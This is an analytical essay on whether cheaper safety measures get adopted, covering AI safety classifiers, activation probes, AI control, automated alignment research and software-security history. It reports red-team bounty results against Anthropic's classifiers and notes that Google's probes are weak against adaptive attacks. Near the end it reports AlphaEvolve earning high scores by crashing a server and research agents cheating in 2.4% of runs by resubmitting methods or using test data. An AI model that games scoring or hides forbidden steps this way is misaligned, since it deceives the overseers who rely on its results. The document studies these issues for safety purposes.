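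Managers' reasons for declining a project often don't show whether the obstacle was economic or institutional. Plants gave reasons for rejecting 12,147 projects. The reason was "still considering" for 27% of them, initial expense for 7%, and a lack of staff to analyse or carry out the project for another 7%. Anderson and Newell could attribute as many as 93% of the rejections to economic reasons and as many as 82% to institutional ones, because most answers fitted both.

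Watching what firms do is a better way to test whether price is holding them back. Researchers could give some developers a finished AI safeguard and help installing it, then compare them with similar developers who received nothing. If the first group still doesn't use the safeguard, its price was not the main problem, and the researchers should look next at lost performance, false refusals or managers' doubts about whether it works. Where no one can run such a trial, it may help to check whether adoption rose when the price fell, provided the law, the threat of lawsuits and public attention stayed much the same over that period.

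Simple comparisons between places or firms can mislead. Before Hassett and Metcalf allowed for lasting differences between households, their figures appeared to show that tax incentives reduced investment. One possible reason is that states whose residents already tended to insulate their homes were less likely to offer incentives. Similarly, researchers may offer the cheapest tools to the developers least inclined to use them.

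A firm may also face two obstacles at once. If its managers have never heard of a measure and the firm could not afford it, neither a price cut nor an information campaign will work alone, so a price cut that seems to have failed may still be necessary alongside a campaign.

### When outsiders decide what gets adopted

So far the firm has weighed each measure by its effect on accidents. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research examines how often AI developers can be expected to choose this way. He describes a model he often uses, in which a developer is willing or able to give up only a limited amount of an AI system's usefulness to make it safer. Usefulness might mean the speed at which the developer makes progress, which a safety measure could slow by 20%. As in Christiano's scheme, people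 who want more safety can either improve the techniques or persuade the developer to sacrifice more usefulness, which Shlegeris calls increasing its safety budget.

The model best fits a developer he calls "rushed" but "reasonable". Such a developer has the same aims and beliefs as the safety researcher but cannot slow down much, perhaps because it thinks that letting a competitor a year behind catch up would be disastrous. It will choose whatever reduces risk most for a given sacrifice, so a technique that requires less sacrifice helps directly. Better evidence about which risks are real also helps, because the developer can move its effort to those risks. Pressing it to sacrifice more would achieve little unless it had misjudged the risks, since it already wants the same balance as the researcher.

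The model can also apply to a developer that cares less about these risks, if people who care more can bargain with it. Valuable employees might threaten to leave unless the company accepts some safety measures. Suppose they get the company to accept a 10% slowdown, and four equally good measures would each slow it by 5%. The employees can then get two of the measures, or all four if research halves the slowdown from each. This works because the employees choose the measures and, since they work there, can see whether the company carries them out.

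Lowering the cost of a safety measure works much less well when the pressure to adopt it comes from people whose beliefs or priorities differ from the organisation's. Shlegeris's examples are regulators, governments, the public and poorly informed staff. A company that wants to quiet internal critics will pick the measures that placate them at the least cost. Outside risk assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience, so the company will focus on those too. Legislators who require particular safeguards must choose them in advance, favour ones that an inspector can verify, and resist lobbying to weaken them.

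These outsiders set m in the adoption condition, and they may attach it to the wrong measures. Suppose the firm in the first example is considering two measures, neither with any commercial benefit. One costs $12 million and lowers the chance of an accident by a full percentage point, but no outsider has heard of it. Its threshold is $10 million, so the firm declines. The other costs $30 million and lowers the chance by only 0.1 points, but the firm expects to lose $40 million if it refuses. Its threshold is $41 million, so the firm adopts it, even though it costs more than twice as much as the first measure and provides a tenth of the protection.

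A law could avoid this by limiting the risk itself and letting companies find the cheapest way to meet the limit. Shlegeris thinks such a law would lead to efficient choices but doubts that governments will pass an effective one. He expects companies to run a risk of AI takeover of something like 10% or 20% a year. That is an extraordinarily high estimate, and he thinks any government that agreed with it would take far more drastic action. If a company's risk assessment showed that it had met a low limit, he would almost certainly suspect that the assessment was wrong.

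Where outsiders decide, Shlegeris recommends judging a proposal by its political feasibility, meaning how much effort it would take to get companies to carry it out. Cost to the company is an important part of this but perhaps not most of it. Feasibility also depends on whether outsiders can understand the request and verify that the company has complied, and on which groups happen to like it. He favours techniques that still work when a company is half-hearted about them. This is partly why he is interested in AI control, which aims to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. He thinks outsiders can test control measures more reliably than they can test whether a system is aligned.

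Shlegeris has also become less enthusiastic about relying on a few concerned employees to implement cheap techniques, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices to reduce risk. He worries that thinking from the company's side for so long made him focus too much on what people with weak influence can do, and too little on how to bring about major changes in how companies handle dangerous AI.

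Shlegeris still thinks it reasonably likely that a small number of people inside AI companies will use cheap techniques to achieve an important part of the reduction in risk. These people have little power to demand sacrifices, so expense and inconvenience can decide whether they use a technique at all. Staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things, and Shlegeris found that considering expense and inconvenience improved his own proposals. In the invented example of two measures, the firm would adopt the neglected one without outside pressure if research halved its cost to $6 million.

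## How research has lowered the cost of safeguards for AI models

Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse provide the best-documented test of premise 2, that research can lower the cost of a safety measure. The company has published running costs, refusal rates and the results of paid attacks for several versions. Its estimate of the computing overhead fell from 23.7% in early 2025 to roughly 1% in January 2026.

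The 2025 system used two classifiers, one to check the user's request and one to check Claude's reply while Claude was writing it. Either could stop the exchange. In the prototype, both classifiers were built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Sharma and colleagues cut the overhead by building the next version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller and cheaper. They reduced false refusals by adding many more harmless topics to the written rules used to generate training examples, and by adjusting the score at which a classifier blocks a conversation.

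Both published figures for that version need careful interpretation. Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% from Anthropic's list prices and a sample of 1,000 conversations. The conversations averaged about 19,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and only 600 of output, so nearly all the classifiers' cost came from reading what users sent. The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals applied to classifiers that looked only for chemical weapons. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, classifiers built with the same methods wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

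### From a dearer classifier to a cheaper system

Further testing had exposed weaknesses in the 2025 design, so Cunningham and colleagues first replaced its two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges each reply together with the request that led to it. The new classifier protected better but cost 50% more to run, because it used a Haiku-sized model to read the replies instead of a smaller one.

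They then built a cascade, a sequence of checks in which a cheap one screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one. An alarm at the first stage leads to a second look instead of a refusal, so developers can let the first stage raise many false alarms without annoying users. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, give the cost of such a system as

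cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of running the first stage on everything, c₂ is the cost of running the second stage on everything, and f is the fraction of traffic that the first stage passes on.

In the 2026 cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, which is less than half as much. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

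The researchers reported that the whole system was 5.4 times cheaper to run than the old exchange classifier. But they had also moved to newer models and improved the software that ran them, and the new second stage on its own would have been three times cheaper than the old classifier. Multiplying that by the saving from the cascade gives almost seven, not 5.4, so some of these figures must be rough. They still suggest that the newer models and better engineering saved at least as much as the cascade.

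Since most of the remaining computation was in the first stage, the researchers replaced that stage with an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal calculations a model has already made. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the text is. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

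Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues averaged its score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. They also gave most weight in training to the points where the probe most strongly predicted harm. Otherwise, training would penalise the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless whenever the conversation later became harmful.

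On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so a weighted average of their scores did better than either alone.

The final system screens all traffic with the probe, passes about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and uses the average of the two scores to decide whether to block. Because the probe costs almost nothing, the total is about 0.055 of the cost of running the Haiku classifier on everything. The earlier cascade cost 0.43 on the same scale, which is 7.9 times as much and agrees with the reported saving of roughly eight times. Most of the saving came from making the first stage nearly free, which alone would have cut the cost from 0.43 to 0.10, and the rest came from passing fewer cases to the second stage.

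The final system is about 29 times cheaper than the 2025 design. It is over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier, but the exchange classifier cost more than the 2025 design it replaced. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Opus models are expensive to run, so the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

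### Whether the cheaper system protects as well

Anthropic offered outside testers top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round, for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Their results for the four systems were:

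| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but testers found only one, which is weak evidence for ranking it above the others. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four on average. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three later systems combined, all of which judge replies in context. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts,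 less than half the earlier rate. The later rounds also gave testers sample questions and the marking criteria, which should have made their task easier.

No one in the reward programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system. That is encouraging, but no one in the programme had fully defeated the cascade either, and experts outside the programme managed to defeat it with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that a cascade might give attackers new opportunities, because a request that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one. The 2026 tests reduce this concern but do not remove it.

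The final step also raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues accepted this small increase in false refusals in return for a large cut in computing.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Similar savings at Google DeepMind make it less likely that Anthropic's result depended on something peculiar to Claude. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by János Kramár and colleagues, describes probes for detecting requests for help with computer attacks. These requests are hard to filter because they closely resemble ordinary programming and legitimate security work.

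The researchers compared their probes with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. They combined the results of nine tests into one error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 2.04%. The probe they selected had an error rate of 2.64% and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much.

They also built a cascade that accepts the probe's answer when the probe is confident either way and sends only the remaining cases to Gemini Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, this implies that about 2% of queries were sent to Flash, assuming they were of average length. The error bars are wide, so the evidence for the cascade's low cost is stronger than the evidence for its greater accuracy. Google has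 since deployed similar probes in public versions of Gemini.

The main weakness of probes was that they performed poorly on inputs unlike their training data. Researchers usually train probes on short texts, and a simple linear probe trained this way missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long inputs. Training on long inputs too was one remedy, but it cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead redesigned the probe to score short stretches of text and keep the highest score, so that a long harmless document could not dilute a brief harmful passage. The new probe, also trained only on short texts, missed 3% of such requests.

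It did less well elsewhere, missing 26% of attacks in conversations with several turns (Flash missed 14%) and 42% of a set of automatically generated attacks (Flash missed 21%). The combined error rate partly hides these failures because it weights false alarms so heavily. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

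### Reserving expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks

The Anthropic and Google systems save money by reusing computation that the model has already done and by spending more only on suspicious cases. A developer could take the second idea further by reserving its most expensive safeguards, such as slow and heavily vetted AI agents, for the 1% or less of tasks that could end in catastrophe.

A developer that applies a safeguard only to dangerous tasks has to find them first, and false alarms could use up most of the saving. Suppose the safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive and 0.1% of tasks are dangerous. If a screening system catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 1.1% of tasks get the safeguard, and the overhead is 109% instead of about 10%.

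Some dangerous tasks are easy to recognise. Work on training or releasing an advanced AI model clearly deserves more care than most office work, and changes to a large company's main database deserve more than changes to a test copy. For other tasks, restricting access to a few vetted agents may be more reliable than trying to predict danger, though this works less well when an agent could do harm through a long series of ordinary-looking steps.

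### Acting once, during training

A classifier adds to the cost of every query. A developer can avoid this running cost by removing dangerous material from the model's training data. The developer pays to filter the data once, and the finished model runs as fast as one trained on unfiltered data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) present filtering training data as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Classifiers are little help for these models because people who run a model on their own computers can leave the developer's classifier out. A safeguard inside the model may therefore be the only kind available.

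But filtering is hard to revise. If a new danger is discovered, Anthropic can rewrite its rules, generate new examples and retrain its classifiers. A developer that relied on filtering would have to retrain the main model, which costs far more. Sharma and colleagues therefore considered filtering less flexible than classifiers. They also noted that attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model often fail to erase all of it. Filtering may also reduce the model's performance, because some of the text that would help a weapons maker would also help a biologist.

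### Safety training that preserves reasoning

Safety training adds nothing to the cost of each query, but it can make the model less capable. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training on flat refusals made a reasoning model almost completely safe but halved its accuracy.

The DeepSeek model that lost little accuracy in those experiments was trained on safety examples from a closely related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggested that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would write anyway. But this model became only slightly safer, so the result doesn't show that developers can avoid the trade-off.

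Researchers have since tried changing the examples and the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one project, RealSafe-R1, that collects safety reasoning from an existing model and keeps only the best. Another, RPSA, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, so that safety training cannot alter them. *SAVeR²* proposes that the developer first teach the model to reason about safety, then select training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally reward the model for answers that pass automatic checks.

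*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) covers model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model. The survey reports that merging worked best in one comparison of several remedies for lost general performance, though a slight loss remained even with the remedies.

The trade-off may be largely due to adding safety training after reasoning training, the order that Huang and colleagues tested. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and found that the three most resistant to attacks were all reasoning models, so strong reasoning and strong safety can exist in the same model. But the comparison covers finished models from different developers, so it can't show how much ability any of them lost in becoming safe. The paper also found that further training may systematically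 weaken a model's safety. If so, a company that adapts a safe model for its own use may have to pay for safety training again.

### Automating the research

Designing and testing safeguards also takes labour, and AI systems have begun to do some of it. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to improve a basic probe. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in error between the starting design and the best the researchers thought possible. The resulting probe performed about as well as the one they had designed themselves.

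The researchers still had to build the tests, look for designs that scored well by chance, and correct faults in the scoring. When they used AlphaEvolve to generate attacks for testing, it sometimes got high scores by crashing the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do more of the research. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial used one processor for about 30 minutes, and the agents could see one another's results. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics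 or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test that the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working the full eight hours allowed. These figures exclude the cost of the processors used for training and of building the system in which the agents ran.

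The agents had other advantages in the comparison. They could test and revise their methods, while the people had to submit an idea without trying it. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the tests, agents searching for promising methods and people refining what the agents find.

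Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. In some, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score, and in others it hid a forbidden step, such as using test data. Automated research therefore needs its own safeguards, and the total cost should include them.

Public tests made this work unusually easy to check, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are difficult to judge. Even if AI agents were not trying to sabotage the research, they could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors noticed, and developers could become wrongly confident that their next model was safe. Using agents for such tasks saves little if people still have to check every step.

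### Whether the savings will last as models improve

A probe should continue to add little computation as models get larger. The computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the model times the width of each layer, meaning how many numbers the layer produces per token. The model's own computation grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so doubling the width roughly halves the probe's share of the total.

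The second stage might have to grow with the model it guards. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, and a small classifier may be unable to interpret some of what a much more capable model writes. Running a second stage as large as the model on all traffic would double the cost, but if the probe still passed on only 5.5% of traffic, the overhead would be about 5.5%.

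The fraction of traffic that the probe passes to the second stage is harder to predict. As models become able to help with more kinds of harm, developers need safeguards in more subjects, including some where dangerous and legitimate requests look alike. If the probe passed on half of all traffic, the same large second stage would add 50% to compute. False refusals could also rise as safeguards cover more of these subjects. The 0.05% refusal rate applied to weapons questions in everyday traffic, whereas the broader safeguards on Claude Fable 5 diverted roughly 8% of tasks in one general test to a weaker model.

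Developers also must pay some costs again for each model. A probe works only with the model whose internal computations it was trained to read, so a new model needs a new probe. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies must keep paying people to attack their safeguards, because automated tests alone can make a system look safer than it is. The 1% overhead covers only the computing needed to run the finished system, so it excludes both costs.

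## Software security: where lower cost was followed by wide adoption

Software security is a good place to test premise 3, that lower cost brings adoption, because engineers have measured the cost of running many security measures, and researchers can scan websites and inspect programs to see which ones people use. Encrypted web connections, some defences against memory errors and safer programming languages all became cheaper and then more common, but other things changed at the same time.

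### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It stops anyone on the network between a visitor and a site from reading or altering what they exchange. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a digitally signed file that ties the site's name to its encryption key. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and each browser accepts only those from authorities on its approved list.

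The safety tax came from obtaining and maintaining the certificate, since the encryption itself added almost nothing to a server's running costs. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate. The site's operator also had to generate keys with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, wait for the authority to respond and configure the server. Installation alone often took more than an hour, and the operator had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and operators let about 20% of trusted certificates lapse.

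Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and removed most of the work of managing them. Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, created it, and EFF lists Cisco and Akamai as founding sponsors. Software on the site's server automatically requests the certificate, proves that it controls the domain, installs the file and later renews it. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to push operators towards automatic renewal, since few people want to renew them by hand that often.

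By January 2019, valid Let's Encrypt certificates covered 155 million site names. The non-profit that runs the service spent about $3.0 million in 2018, or roughly two cents per name, not counting donated services. Despite the competition, commercial certificate authorities' prices were the same or higher in 2019.

Before Let's Encrypt, an authority called StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged for cancelling them, which many sites had to do in 2014 after a serious flaw exposed their keys. Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt succeeded because it was the first to combine free certificates with full automation. Around 200 hosting companies, which run websites on behalf of their owners, built Let's Encrypt into their systems. Some then switched on encryption for every customer, which would have been hard if they had needed to pay for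 each certificate. Automation also allowed the small non-profit behind Let's Encrypt to issue hundreds of millions of free certificates.

### How much of the growth came from the lower cost

In 2015, browsers loaded 30–45% of pages over HTTPS. By 2019, the share was 72–95%, according to Google's data from Chrome. The timing fits premise 3, but most of this growth cannot have come directly from free certificates. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates secured only 3.7% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. The most popular sites, which account for much of the traffic, mostly bought their certificates elsewhere. A company with millions of visitors could always afford $178 for a certificate, so it must have had another reason to encrypt.

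Let's Encrypt played a much larger role when measured by sites instead of page loads. It had issued more than half of the certificates in use in January 2019, and most of the sites using it were new to HTTPS. Its share was larger when less popular sites were included, rising from 5% of encrypted sites in the top thousand to 35% in the top million. Small sites had been the least likely to encrypt, and many used shared hosting services that offered no way to do so. Price and labour were probably the main barriers for these sites.

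Google was also pressing site owners to encrypt. In August 2014 it announced that its search engine would rank encrypted sites slightly higher. In January 2017 Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. In the adoption condition, these changes raised m, the expected penalty for going without the measure, while Let's Encrypt lowered c.

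Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular throughout, which helps to show when the change happened:

| Date of count | Sites without encryption | Sites using Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, before launch | 62,142 (44%) | 0 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 (40%) | 330 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 (34%) | 8,199 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 (21%) | 18,326 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 (14%) | 30,229 |

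Nearly 6,000 of these sites started encrypting between the first two counts, when Let's Encrypt had barely opened, so adoption was already rising. Adoption then slowed during the first full year of free certificates. The number of unencrypted sites fell fastest in the eleven months after February 2017, just after Chrome's first warnings. Let's Encrypt gained about 10,000 of the tracked sites in that period, but other authorities gained about 8,000. Among long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt in 2019, three quarters had previously held a certificate from another authority, so for many of them Let's Encrypt saved money on a measure they had already adopted.

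These figures suggest that cost alone does not explain the change among popular sites. It is unclear how much the warnings contributed, because hosting companies were also adding automatic certificates in 2017, and the two probably reinforced each other. Owners of small sites had more reason to use a free certificate once visitors saw a warning, and Google could more easily justify labelling every unencrypted page when the remedy was free. There is no comparison group of sites that faced the warnings but had to pay for certificates, so no one can separate their effects precisely.

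### Defences against memory errors

Programs written in C or C++ find data through pointers, which hold locations in memory. Neither language checks that a pointer still leads to the data it was meant for. An attacker who finds a faulty pointer can often use it to read secrets, alter data or take control of the program.

In *SoK*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) reviewed three decades of attempts to protect such programs without rewriting them. They concluded that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to become widely used in finished products. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%, the figure in the rules of a Microsoft prize for new defences. The table lists some of the protections they reviewed and how much each slowed programs on standard tests of processor speed.

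| Protection | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the execution of data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Random memory layout, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% | 25% | No |
| Random memory layout, whole program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
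| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | No |

Developers accepted stack cookies, which give partial protection and barely slow a program. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. A stack cookie is a secret value placed next to that address. An attacker who overflows the neighbouring memory to change the address also overwrites the cookie, and the program stops when it finds the wrong value. Stack cookies do not detect an attacker who can write to the address directly. SoftBound with CETS checks every use of a pointer and can stop all memory errors, but makes programs take more than twice as long to run.

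The random memory layout is the most useful comparison because the protection was the same on 32-bit and 64-bit systems and only the slowdown differed. It moves code and data to unpredictable places, so an attacker doesn't know where to send the program. On 32-bit Linux systems, it didn't slow shared libraries but slowed the main program by about 10% on average. Most Linux distributions used it for the libraries and left the main program at a fixed address, even though one fixed section gives attackers a way around the protection. The slowdown is much smaller on 64-bit processors, and Ubuntu, a popular Linux distribution, later made it the default there for the main program as well.

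Most of the other comparisons involve a second obstacle besides overhead. Write Integrity Testing had an overhead near the 10% limit, which Szekeres and colleagues considered low. They blamed its failure on compatibility, since it raised false alarms when a protected program used an ordinary library. The shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of return addresses, had an overhead of only 5% but had trouble with the way some programs handle errors. Baggy Bounds Checking is the clearest case of a protection whose only obstacle was speed, because the review lists no compatibility problem for it.

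The 10% figure is therefore a rough ceiling, and protections below it were not always adopted. Every widely adopted protection in the table had an average overhead of about zero. The figures are approximate because they come mainly from the techniques' inventors, who tested them on different machines and programs. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers were above the ceiling and their successors were well below it, but a limit for ordinary software may not apply to AI developers.

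Developers accept much larger slowdowns when only they experience them. AddressSanitizer, a tool that finds memory errors during testing, slows programs by 73%, yet Szekeres and colleagues thought it might be one of the two most widely used tools of its kind. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says his team ran AddressSanitizer on every change to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. But they shipped the macOS and Linux versions with a setting that removed checks for reads and writes beyond the end of a block of data. They kept the checks on Windows, so developers do not always choose speed.

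Later experience fits the broad finding, although it doesn't establish 10% as the exact limit. Google (2024) still describes defences such as stack cookies as a recurring overhead that often puts security in conflict with other product goals. Chipmakers provided one way to reduce this overhead, because a check built into the processor adds almost none. Blocking the execution of data became standard after processors supported it.

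### Writing new Android code in safer languages

A more thorough remedy is to stop writing in C and C++. Rust offers similar control over the machine, and its compiler rejects most code that could cause a memory error, so much of the checking happens before the program runs. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues called rewriting existing software in safer languages unrealistic because billions of lines of C and C++ already existed.

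Google found a cheaper way to use the remedy on Android, its operating system for phones. Around 2019 it began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and left most old code alone except to fix bugs. This works because old code has fewer flaws left in it. If a flaw survives for λ years on average before someone finds and fixes it, the fraction still there after t years is

e^(−t/λ)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, which is close to Google's own experience, five-year-old code retains e^(−2), or about 14%, of the flaws it had when new. A wider study of open-source software implies a slower decline, to about 29%. Either way, rewriting the oldest code would take a lot of work and remove relatively few flaws. Google simulated a program that doubled in size every six years while its developers moved new code to safe languages over ten years. The number of memory flaws fell sharply, even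 though the program contained more unsafe code at the end than at the start.

Android's record has been better than the simulation. Memory errors accounted for 76% of its security flaws in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Their number fell as well. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) gives 223 memory flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 in 2024. These figures imply that Android's total number of flaws fell by about half. Google was also strengthening its old C and C++ code during these years, and it thinks this may be why the results beat the simulation. The change of language therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

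In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) reports that the share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory safety bugs fell below 20% in 2025. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Withdrawing a change can hold up other teams and require an investigation. If these differences come from the language, new Android code now takes less work to write in Rust than in C++, even though Rust is safer.

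The comparison covers only Google's Android developers, many of whom write in both languages, which makes it fairer than a comparison between companies. But developers may use the two languages for different work. C++ changes are more likely to involve old code that many other parts of the system depend on, and such changes could be riskier in any language. The figures also leave out the cost of training engineers and building tools to connect the two languages. Vander Stoep suspects that Rust reviews got faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had gained experience, so using Rust presumably cost more in the early years.

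The order of events matters for premise 3. Google committed to safe languages around 2019, when it could not have known that Rust would save review time six years later. It says it made the decision because memory flaws were becoming more costly and complex to deal with. Going without safe languages had become more expensive, and Google paid much of that cost itself through emergency fixes and repeated updates. Low conversion costs made the policy feasible, and the later savings probably helped it spread. By 2025 Google was adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android each year. Google has also tried to lower the cost for others, for example with a $1 million grant to the Rust Foundation to make the two languages easier to combine.

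### Converting an existing program with AI

Android avoided converting its old code, but AI may now be reducing the work that conversion takes. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, first wrote it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves the programmer to manage memory. By 2026 Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig and a long list of memory bugs. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to move it to Rust, with all other work on it suspended. He says the team would never have done that and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time.

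Instead, he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to convert the program in eleven days in May 2026. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file line by line, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided up and fixed. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner could reuse these tests because they were written in a different language from the program. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting Sumner's own time. Three engineers working for a year would have cost more than that unless they averaged $55,000 or less each.

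The conversion introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and the new version corrects 128 bugs in the old one. It also keeps the checks that the macOS and Linux versions used to leave out, yet it ran 2–5% faster in Sumner's tests on Linux. Some of that gain comes from better optimisation across languages, so the checks may still slow it down. About 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust permits some operations that its compiler cannot verify. That share may fall as the team rewrites code that still follows the old Zig design.

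Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's product and had unusual access to it, but some of his account is easy to check. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the new version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files. Anthropic had therefore put the converted program into regular use.

It is more debatable whether Bun needed a safer language. Sumner does not blame Zig for the bugs and says other projects that use Zig do not have them. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, recalls that Sumner used to rush into problems he was not yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results. If the bugs came partly from the way the team worked, changing languages might help less elsewhere.

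Bun is also a single case with favourable conditions. Many old programs lack tests as thorough as Bun's, and without them a team would struggle to tell whether a translation behaved like the original. Cheap conversion could also make it easier for a company to abandon a safe language after adopting it. In a comment that Willison quoted on the day of the merge, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto wrote that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, which made Rust expendable. Still, the lower cost led Sumner's team to complete a project they had ruled out, as premise 3 predicts.

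### What helped these measures spread

Each successful measure worked with the software people already had. Another authority that browsers trusted had vouched for Let's Encrypt, so its certificates worked in nearly every browser from the start. DANE, an earlier free alternative built on DNSSEC, needed browsers to change first. Existing programs could use stack cookies without being rewritten by hand, and Android's new Rust code could run beside its old C++. Write Integrity Testing lacked this advantage and was not widely adopted, despite its modest overhead. A research team that halves a safeguard's overhead may therefore achieve little if customers still have to rebuild their systems to use it.

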